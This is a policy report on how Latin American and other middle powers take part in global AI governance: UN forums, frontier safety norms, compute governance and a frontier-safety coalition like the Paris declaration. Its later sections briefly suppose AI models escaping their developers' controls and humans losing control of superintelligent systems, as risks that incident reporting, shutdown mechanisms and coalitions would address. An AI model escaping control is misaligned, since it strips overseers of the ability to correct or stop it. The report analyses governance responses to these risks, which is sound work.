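# Latin American and other middle powers in global AI governance

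## Who the middle powers are and where AI rules are negotiated

Global AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and talks through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. The United States and China dominate the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a UN scientific panel showing that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, are also based in these two countries. All other countries share the remaining computing power, roughly 10%, use models made elsewhere, and bear some of the risk.

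The people who run the talks often come from countries without leading AI companies. El Salvador, for example, has about six million people and no AI company near the frontier. In March 2026 UN members elected its ambassador to the UN, Egriselda López, to chair the Global Mechanism for 2026–2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The Mechanism is the UN's permanent forum on cyber security, which the UN calls the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs). In July López also co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

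Chairing the Dialogue does not guarantee influence, and the position is partly temporary because ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea will co-chair in 2027. Still, the gap between the states that build the models and those that preside over the talks is wide enough to need explaining. Coalitions of the presiding states may be able to shape safety rules for frontier models or the governance of the computing power behind them, or they may only host the meetings.

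### Three definitions of a middle power

States that rank between the most and least powerful are usually called middle powers. In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero described a class of states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after the Second World War. Patrick (2026) traces this history in *The Middle Power Moment* and finds that there are still no accepted criteria for middle powers and no agreed list of them.

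Middle powers can be defined by material rank, meaning population, economic output and military strength. A rough version counts every member of the G20, the club of large economies, except the United States and China. This includes Brazil, Canada and South Korea but not El Salvador, which ranks far lower. It also includes Russia, and some governments describe themselves differently (Brazil prefers to be a "major" or "emerging" power). Sources also disagree about which countries rank too high to be middle powers. According to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment*, the World Economic Forum counts all five permanent members of the UN Security Council as great powers, which excludes France and Britain, while Patrick would at least consider including them.

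Others define middle powers by conduct, as states that broker deals, propose institutions and have a reputation for solving shared problems. The standard case is the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, designed the first UN peacekeeping force to get Britain and France out of a war they had started. South Korea has also long been called a middle power. Brazil has a newer but fair claim to the label because in November 2025 it hosted a UN climate conference that produced 29 consensus agreements without the United States present.

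El Salvador is arguably a middle power by this standard, since chairing two UN processes in one year is the relevant kind of conduct. But Patrick says a credible middle power also needs the capacity to have an impact, a record of doing so, and independence from the great powers. El Salvador's record in AI is short, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. If joining counts against its independence, it also counts against that of Germany and the Netherlands, which joined at the same time. Patrick concedes that a definition of this kind is partly subjective, which seems hard to avoid.

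The newest definition is based on a state's position in the AI economy rather than its general standing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if it meets two conditions. First, it hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. Second, its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some power over how firms deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Earlier writers on AI had used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that test because it excluded states such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws would impose heavy requirements on developers.

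This definition takes its frontier threshold from a 2025 California law: 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which others build products on, but outside estimates put their models below that threshold. Canada therefore counts as a middle power, though one large training run could change that.

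Their sample of twenty includes Brazil, Canada and South Korea, as well as Kenya, Peru and Taiwan, which are not G20 members. It does not include El Salvador or Costa Rica. Their omission is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers also chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read. The second condition is the main obstacle for El Salvador. Like nearly every country, it hosts no frontier developer, but its market gives it little leverage over those who build these models.

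| State | Material rank | Diplomatic conduct | Position in the AI economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | In | In, as a newer entrant | In |
| Canada | In | In, the standard example | In, but close to the boundary because of Cohere |
| South Korea | In | In | In |
| El Salvador | Out | Arguable, on two UN chairs and a short record | Doubtful: no frontier developer, but little market weight |

For the politics of AI rules, the most useful definition of a middle power is a state other than the United States or China that hosts no developer of the most capable models but has weight as a market, supplier, regional leader or negotiator. Small states such as Costa Rica and El Salvador qualify only as negotiators. Neither would count by size, but Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created the Global Dialogue, and an account that left such states out would miss some of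 those doing the negotiating.

### Safety norms and computing power

These states could, for example, try to shape a frontier safety norm, meaning a shared rule (binding or not) on how companies test, secure, release, report on or halt frontier models. Schwab and colleagues collect examples from existing texts. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" to perform adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The clearest examples of prohibited capabilities come from weaker texts, such as non-binding ethics guidance from the United Arab Emirates that rules out systems that could autonomously hurt or deceive people.

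A ban on a use, such as scraping facial images from the internet, forbids something a person does with an AI system, so an authority can enforce it only after somebody has done it. A ban on a capability covers what a model can do in anyone's hands, so in principle a tester can check for a breach before release, though the test may not be good enough to find one.

The other candidate is compute governance, which means using control over chips, data centres and cloud services to monitor, allow or limit AI development. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and people think this hardware can be governed because of four of its properties.

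Computing power is detectable because large data centres need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which makes them difficult to hide from satellites and grid operators. It is also countable, since chips are discrete objects and an outsider can estimate how many operations a training run used. Laws can therefore set numerical thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

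Compute can also be withheld. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and a seller can refuse to sell it, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a model or an algorithm can copy it again for almost nothing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal that relies on this, in which manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to a US-led project of allied states. Finally, compute comes from few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. These stages of production are chokepoints, where a few suppliers can stop or slow everyone downstream.

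Compute is an imperfect means of controlling AI. The number of operations measures what went into a model, not what it can do, and better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability. The chokepoints in its supply chain still matter a good deal for middle powers, because some lie on their territory. Even the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would put the United States and China in charge of halting progress towards AI far beyond human ability, anticipates adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the governing council.

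### The forums

The talks have grown up in separate places, mostly without reference to one another. In order of starting date:

- 2004–2021: six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on ICT security, each with limited membership, worked out how states should behave in cyberspace.
- Since 2017: a different expert group has met in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, under a 1980 arms treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.
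- 2019–2025: the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) took the ICT security talks to all UN members, in two rounds.
- Since 2023: governments have held AI summits outside the UN, in Britain, South Korea, France and, in 2026, India.
- Since 2024: the UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI, beginning with one that the United States proposed on safe and trustworthy systems and one that China proposed on helping poorer countries build capacity.
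- Since 2025: a further General Assembly resolution, 79/325, has provided for the Global Dialogue and for a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, whose yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", in the wording that CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes.
- Since 2026: the Global Mechanism has carried on the OEWG's work as a permanent body, with a plenary every year and a review conference every fifth.

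EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the OEWG had no mandate to deal with AI. López's two chair roles in 2026 therefore put the cyber and AI tracks under overlapping leadership for the first time. The Mechanism has no end date, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and will need another decision to continue after that.

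Before the Dialogue, most international work on AI took place in smaller clubs such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich economies. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all of them developed, took part in every one, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. These clubs still exist, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare their approaches and perhaps make them compatible, rather than a replacement for them. The United States and China are also recruiting members for their own organisations. The US-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, and in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

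### Consensus, votes, resolutions and treaties

People who speak of "UN rules" can easily confuse how states adopt a text with what kind of text it is.

States can adopt a text by consensus or by vote. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes if nobody does, even if some states dislike it. In March 2026, Russia expressed "deep disquiet" at how UN officials had handled López's candidacy but let the appointment through. One objection would have stopped it, which is why EU Cyber Direct calls the consensus rule a de facto veto for every state. The expert group on autonomous weapons works under the same rule.

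The General Assembly prefers consensus but can vote. Each of the 193 members has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those present and voting, and important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. A text can therefore pass even if the United States, China or both oppose it, but the vote does not make them comply.

A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. Adopting it by consensus rather than by a vote gives it more political weight but no more legal force. The Assembly can bind the UN itself, for instance by setting its budget or creating a new body. Resolution 79/325 could therefore create a panel and a dialogue, but it does not oblige any state or company to do anything about an AI model.

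A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and they must then usually write its terms into domestic law before those terms apply to companies. So if the United States declined to join a treaty on frontier models, it would have no obligations under that treaty, and American developers would be subject to its terms only through the laws of countries where they do business. The one binding international treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Five of the eleven states outside the Council that helped negotiate it were Latin American. Schwab and colleagues note that the convention covers AI systems in general and contains nothing aimed at the special risks of the most capable models.

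The one exception on the UN side is the Security Council. Its decisions can bind every member, but the United States and China each hold a veto. The Council held its first meeting on safety risks from frontier AI in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

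### Three positions and six disputes

People who advise middle powers have proposed three different strategies. One is to make AI rules at the UN, with every state taking part. Another is to form a smaller coalition on frontier safety without waiting for other states to join. The third is to leave frontier AI to those who build it and focus their limited effort on securing access to the models and governing how people use them.

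Much of the disagreement is about facts that can be checked against the record. The UN strategy looks better if states without great cyber power helped shape the UN's cyber norms. It also depends on what happens when a majority votes without the major military powers, and on whether the AI resolutions, the Global Dialogue and the summits have had any effect beyond the meetings themselves. Any strategy that relies on Latin America as a bloc requires Latin American states to act together on AI. The choice between a frontier coalition and a policy of access and use depends heavily on whether national law outside the United States and China can bind frontier developers, and on whether middle powers have any leverage over computing power that they could use without serious harm to themselves.

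## The case for making AI rules at the UN with every state taking part

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has called for multilateral rules on AI in each of his last three speeches to the UN General Assembly. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he mentioned the cooperation organisation that China was proposing and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7. He said that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*.

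The G77 and China, a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries, takes much the same view. So do the diplomats from El Salvador and Costa Rica who led UN processes on AI, and a good many Latin American NGOs. They want different things from the rules, but their argument for making them at the UN runs roughly as follows:

1. Those who bear a risk should have a say in governing it.
2. States do not obey rules that a few others wrote without them.
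3. Only at the UN does a small state have the same vote as a large one.
4. A state cannot make AI safe for its people without access to computing power, skills and data.

### The argument from universality

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, set out most of this argument in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They argue that a few states and firms hold the computing power, data and talent, while the consequences of AI cross every border. They cite UN figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such data centres.

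Latin American organisations add that their region already bears some of AI's burdens. In Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper for the Global Dialogue, they cite workers who label data and moderate content, often in precarious conditions, and data centres that need cooling water where it is already scarce. The region receives about 1.12% of global investment in AI.

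A seat for every government may not give these people a say, since some governments do not consult the people they represent. Paloma Lara Castro of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights NGO, raised a version of this problem in her March 2026 *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She said that groups from the Global South must be able to shape the agenda and not merely attend. She also asked the organisers to look beyond New York for a venue, because US migration policy could keep participants out. New York will still host the next session.

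The claim about obedience has less support. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but expect rules from these groups to reflect their members' power and to lack legitimacy elsewhere. They don't show that states disobey rules for these reasons, and there are counterexamples. In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the London policy institute Chatham House presents the European Union's AI Act as a possible basis for standards in other countries, though those countries had no part in writing it.

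The argument faces a further difficulty with frontier safety, where compliance matters most in two countries and a handful of companies. They may refuse a rule for reasons unrelated to which states were left out of the negotiations. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Universal participation seems more useful for rules on deployment, or for preventing developers from avoiding rules by moving to a country with laxer laws.

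States have equal votes in the General Assembly, but nobody votes at the Global Dialogue, which is a non-negotiating forum. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Egriselda López, the Dialogue's Salvadoran co-chair, described it as a universal forum that member states had set up themselves and said it should produce tangible outcomes. An equal right to attend also does little for delegations that cannot pay for travel. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the organisers depend on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

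Lula doesn't think the UN works well. In his September 2026 speech, published in Terra's *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra* (2026), he says the UN's credibility has never been so low and calls the Security Council veto a defect built into the Charter. His faith in universal participation therefore seems to rest on the General Assembly, where Brazil's vote counts as much as any other state's, and not on the Security Council, the only UN body that can bind every state.

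### Why they tie safety to access

The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). This can sound like a change of subject to someone worried about frontier models, but the Latin American position paper makes the point better.

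A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of how it behaves. Testing takes computing power, trained evaluators and data in the languages people speak, and the paper notes that the leading models perform unevenly in the region's languages. It therefore calls for regional testbeds and audit laboratories whose results other countries would recognise. Richer states share this concern. President Macron of France told the Assembly in September that countries need the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua.

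This is probably the strongest part of the case, although it supports less than its advocates ask for. Evaluating a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the argument justifies test facilities and trained staff more easily than a national model or a large data centre. Linking the two subjects also creates a bargain in which poorer states would cooperate on safety in return for access. This might win votes for safety rules, or it might delay them until governments agree about money.

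### What they have asked for

Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) in New York on 8 April, during consultations on how to organise the Dialogue. Much of the statement concerns procedure. The group wanted travel support for developing countries, clarity about interpretation, and no overlapping meetings, because many of its delegations are small. It also wanted more time with the Scientific Panel's experts.

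The G77 asked for a clearer link between the Dialogue and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, more attention to financing (including a proposed Global Fund on AI), and sessions on uses of AI in agriculture, education and health. It wanted the Dialogue to consider jobs, the accountability of technology companies, and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. It also asked for discussion of the UN's central role in governing AI.

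The G77 asked for the Dialogue to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' capacity to build AI and benefit from it. Diplomats use this phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without UN approval, and some would extend it to export controls on chips. If the phrase covers those controls, the G77 regards withholding chips, one of the main tools of compute governance, as a harm. China, the main target of such controls, negotiates alongside the group.

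Lara Castro's requests in March were shorter and more focused on rights. She wanted the Dialogue to be based on international human rights law, to connect the separate debates on data and AI, and to address labour, gender-based violence and the environmental footprint of AI infrastructure. She also wanted concrete outputs, and suggested starting with moratoria and bans on uses that seriously threaten human rights, such as facial recognition at protests.

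The regional position paper is much more detailed. Thirty organisations from ten countries, along with regional and international groups, contributed to it through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in June. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version. Derechos Digitales is not among them, so the paper doesn't represent all of Latin American civil society. Its contributors ask for a binding international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. They also want a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, and a rule that no agreement between countries may lower existing safeguards.

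They also propose seven "red lines", or outright prohibitions. These cover:

- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass biometric surveillance and remote biometric identification in public spaces
- social scoring
- predictive policing based on profiling
- biometric categorisation by race, beliefs, health and similar traits
- emotion recognition in work, education, migration and policing
- systems that decide matters such as credit, benefits or justice without meaningful human oversight or a route of appeal

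Brazil's position has changed little since 2024, when Lula warned the Assembly of an "oligopoly of knowledge" held by a few people and companies. O Jacaré's *Lula* (2024) quotes him asking for an "emancipatory" AI that respects human rights, protects personal data and serves peace. In 2025, according to the official text on the United Nations site, he said Brazil was relying on multilateral governance to reduce the risks of AI, in line with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement UN members adopted in 2024. Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that he raised the issue at the G7 in France in June 2026 and tied it to digital sovereignty, meaning each country's freedom to choose its own technological path.

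His latest Assembly speech, on 22 September 2026, was harsher. According to Xinhua, he accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission.

### What "safety" means to them

Most of these requests have little to do with the most capable models specifically. The table compares three of the texts on three concerns that people working on frontier safety usually put first.

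| Text | Loss of human control over AI | Dangerous capabilities | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77, April 2026 | None | None | None |
| Lara Castro, March 2026 | None | None | None, but a reference to calls for a pause in building data centres |
| Globethics, for the July 2026 Dialogue | Not by name, but a request for human oversight of frontier and agentic systems | In passing, as "emerging capabilities and dual-use risks" | None |

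The pause on data centres would limit the computing power available for training if governments enforced it widely, but Lara Castro mentioned it for other reasons. Its supporters want construction to stop until companies disclose the effects of data centres on the environment and human rights. Construction could presumably then resume at any scale.

The regional paper comes closest to addressing frontier safety. Its contributors give priority to harms that have already happened, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems", and recommend cooperating with the international network of AI safety institutes. Agentic systems carry out tasks with little human intervention. But the specific duties the contributors would place on frontier developers mostly concern language and money, such as reporting which languages their models cover and helping pay to digitise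 indigenous and creole ones. All seven red lines ban uses of AI rather than capabilities such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

The paper's chapter on safety uses "trustworthy AI" to mean transparency, privacy, non-discrimination, accountability, human oversight and explainability. These priorities reflect the region's problems and what its regulators can do about them. The contributors cite an industry report which found that deepfake incidents in the region rose by 255% between 2023 and 2024. A regulator in Bogotá or Lima can act against fraud that uses a cloned voice, but it is less clear what either could do about a model being trained in California. López and Tammsaar put a similar emphasis on digital divides, capacity, human rights and children when they summed up the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally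 published*.

Lula has warned about losing control of AI, but at a domestic event, a ceremony for a fertiliser plant in June 2026. He called AI a monster that would escape human understanding and regulate itself. He said it would soon no longer need people, who would then have lost control of something they created. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) reports the remarks, which Lula presented as his intuition. They show that the worry exists at the top of the Brazilian government, but not that Brazil has made it a negotiating position. In New Delhi four months earlier, the dangers he listed included disinformation, autonomous weapons and the exploitation of labour, according to LatestLY's *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI governance at India summit*.

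The case for the UN is compatible with stronger frontier norms, and some of its supporters have proposed them. Camelli and de Mooij want a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with common tests, shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers would have to disclose information. In September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. So far, the more specific ideas have come from a research centre and a UN official, not from the developing countries whose votes would pass them in the Assembly.

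### Whether weak text is worth having

The main objection is that universal forums produce weak texts. A document that every government can accept tends to contain only what the least willing government will allow, and nobody has to carry it out. Chatham House favours continuing the Dialogue but accepts that the Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

Lula has conceded much of this. In his speech opening the General Assembly (United Nations, *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU*, 2024), he said that the difficult adoption of that year's Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact as an annex, showed a weakened capacity to negotiate. He attributed the Pact's limited scope to going in circles around whatever commitments were possible. Two days earlier, he had called the Compact "a starting point" and complained that most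 multilateral bodies lack the means to enforce their decisions (Government of Brazil, *President Lula's speech at the Summit of the Future opening in New York*).

Supporters of this approach see even a weak text as a starting point for later rules if all states are present, because nobody can later dismiss it as the work of a select group. Camelli and de Mooij argue that progress on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness came only after governments had gathered scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes. The UN's work on AI has followed a similar path. In 2024 an advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, governments endorsed both in the Compact, and the Assembly created them in 2025.

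Campaigners also use such texts. The General Assembly has already urged states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Lara Castro relied on this when she asked the Dialogue to help put repeated calls for bans into practice, so she did not have to argue for the principle first.

At the Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed a more technical way to build on the base. Countries would aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning just enough common ground for their different rules to work together. Chatham House thinks this could include shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible systems for reporting incidents. A common incident report form would be a modest frontier safety norm if it covered the most capable models and their developers filled it in.

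These examples give the reply some support, but so far they have produced institutions and principles, not new duties for companies. Even the regional position paper leaves the choice of venue open. It calls for a new binding instrument and also urges states to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which came from outside the UN.

The reply also depends on having time. Guterres called for stronger governance of emerging technologies in 2021, and the first Dialogue, a two-day meeting with no power to negotiate, took place five years later. Someone who expects AI to change slowly can accept that pace, but anyone who expects models with dangerous capabilities within a few years has reason to look for a forum that can act sooner, even if most states are missing from it.

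## The case for a smaller coalition on frontier safety

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old rules-based order was not coming back and that countries like his should stop waiting for it. He listed the UN among the institutions under threat. He proposed replacing the old order with "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue, made up of states that share enough interests to act on it (transcript in World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026*, 2026).

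His reasoning was mostly about bargaining. A middle power that negotiates alone with a great power starts from weakness, and those that negotiate separately compete to be the most accommodating. If they combine, they can share the cost of becoming less dependent and may get better terms. Most of the speech was about the end of the old order and how middle powers should respond, with examples from trade, defence and minerals. Apart from a mention of investment, he spent one sentence on AI, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). He did not discuss testing or halting frontier models.

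Others extended the argument to frontier safety. The UN is slow, and neither the US nor China has accepted binding international rules on frontier models. A dozen willing states could agree on tests or reporting duties within months, put them into practice and let others join later. It is less clear why a company in California would follow these rules.

### From Davos to Paris

In June 2026, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio oversees. Journalists could report what people said but not who said it. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers thought that middle powers could create an authority over AI companies that was independent of both the United States and China. One advocate, recently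 back from California, said that some people working on frontier models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were very concerned about the pace of development. The advocate said these people wanted middle powers to step in because they did not think the American government was reliable.

This evidence is weak because it is an unnamed person's account of conversations with an unknown number of unnamed employees. The account also differs from what their bosses asked for. At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

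A policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to the Davos speech. The adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that middle powers would have to act together for such a demand to carry any weight. The US government, which needed no coalition, had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before.

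Canada's agreements with European partners have focused heavily on capacity. In February, Canada launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents the alliance as a way to build up both countries' capabilities, reduce their dependence on others and help shape global standards. At a summit in Montréal on 30 October, Canada and the European Union launched an Alliance for the Future and began working out how Canada could become the EU's first associate member.

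At the summit, Canada joined the EU's joint supercomputing programme, which will give Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The two sides also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). The joint statement, the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), adds plans to work together on cloud services, computing power, data, models and software. None of these measures regulates frontier developers, but shared computing power and closer markets would help a group that wanted to do so.

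Efforts on frontier safety advanced separately that autumn. On 21 September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Britain is an awkward case because Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

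On 9 November, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on either list.

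Proposals for such a coalition differ mainly in what happens to a developer or state that refuses to cooperate. The consequences could range from some damage to its reputation, to lost customers, to a trade embargo.

### Shared testing and incident reporting

The mildest version relies on habit. Governments set up institutes that can test frontier models, and developers give them access before release. The institutes use similar methods and publish their results in the same format, so that officials in Ottawa can use a finding from Tokyo. Companies report serious incidents, such as a model escaping its controls, using shared categories. If enough developers do this for long enough, customers and legislators start to expect it, and a developer that refuses has to explain why. The practice is then a frontier safety norm, even if no law requires it.

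The Paris declaration is an attempt at such a coalition. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and protocols. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

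Some of the field's most prominent people had asked for parts of this at the Security Council's September meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, countries' incident counts cannot be compared. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities for themselves.

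The companies' support makes this version feasible, since testers need access to the models. It may also mean that the commitments require little of the companies. Under the declaration, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not agree to set one up. The text contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

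Britain's experience gives reasons for both hope and doubt about a smaller coalition. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But the institute has no legal power to compel companies to hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its access to their models has been under threat. A coalition of such institutes would have more testers and perhaps more prestige, but each would still need developers' permission to test their models.

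### Common conditions for selling models

A coalition could instead agree that no developer may offer a frontier model in any member's market until it has met the same few safety requirements. These might include an independent test, a duty to report incidents and adequate protection against theft of the model. Members would recognise each other's tests, so a developer would go through the process only once. A developer that refused would lose customers in every member state, which should be a stronger deterrent than losing them in one.

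This arrangement does not need consent from the United States or China, because it governs the sale of models in the coalition's territory, not their development elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already does something like this for 27 countries, and a wider coalition could build on it. The new trade agreement and talks on associate membership make Canada a plausible first partner, although neither is about frontier safety.

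Members would not need identical laws. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes a goal of "functional equivalence", in which countries use different legal and technical means to reach the same standard of security and accountability. One member might license models, while another relies on heavy liability for harm. The Paris declaration is a possible starting point because its signatories commit to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise. If Canadian, French and Japanese authorities recognised the same standard and refused models that did not meet it, the voluntary promise would become close to a condition for entering those markets.

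Whether developers would comply or leave depends on the size of the market and the reach of national laws. Even if they stayed, a rule that applies at the point of sale would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally, and a model could escape its developer's control before anyone buys it. The coalition could examine a developer's overall conduct before letting it sell anything, but its inspectors would then need access to premises in another country.

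Models that anyone can download pose a different problem, because there may be no seller to refuse. The Paris signatories acknowledge the related danger that people will remove the safeguards from such models.

The coalition also has to stay united. If a developer offers its newest model only in countries with lighter conditions, each member has a reason to lighten its own, and those that don't will face complaints from their own businesses. A small coalition can monitor its members more easily than a large one, but it has less to offer a developer, so the most cohesive coalition and the one with the largest market may well have different members.

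### Deterring superintelligence

In late 2025 the AI company Conjecture made a far more confrontational proposal. Its argument starts from a forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that access to AI capabilities will come to determine almost everything about how states fare against one another. Once AI does most AI research, the state with the best systems would also improve them fastest, and its lead would grow until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could resist it.

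Middle powers do badly in this forecast because they lack the means to compete seriously and cannot stop a superpower on their own. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* suggests that their remaining option may be a "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The wager also requires the superpower to keep control of its own AI, and its allies have little or no say over that. If this is right, most middle powers would be better off if nobody, including their allies, built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

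Conjecture proposes that middle powers work together to prevent dangerous AI research, using trade and supplies as leverage. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to states outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a state went ahead with dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, then embargoes, and finally economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. The agreement could start without either superpower, and members would try to make the penalties for continuing the AI race severe enough that the superpowers preferred to join.

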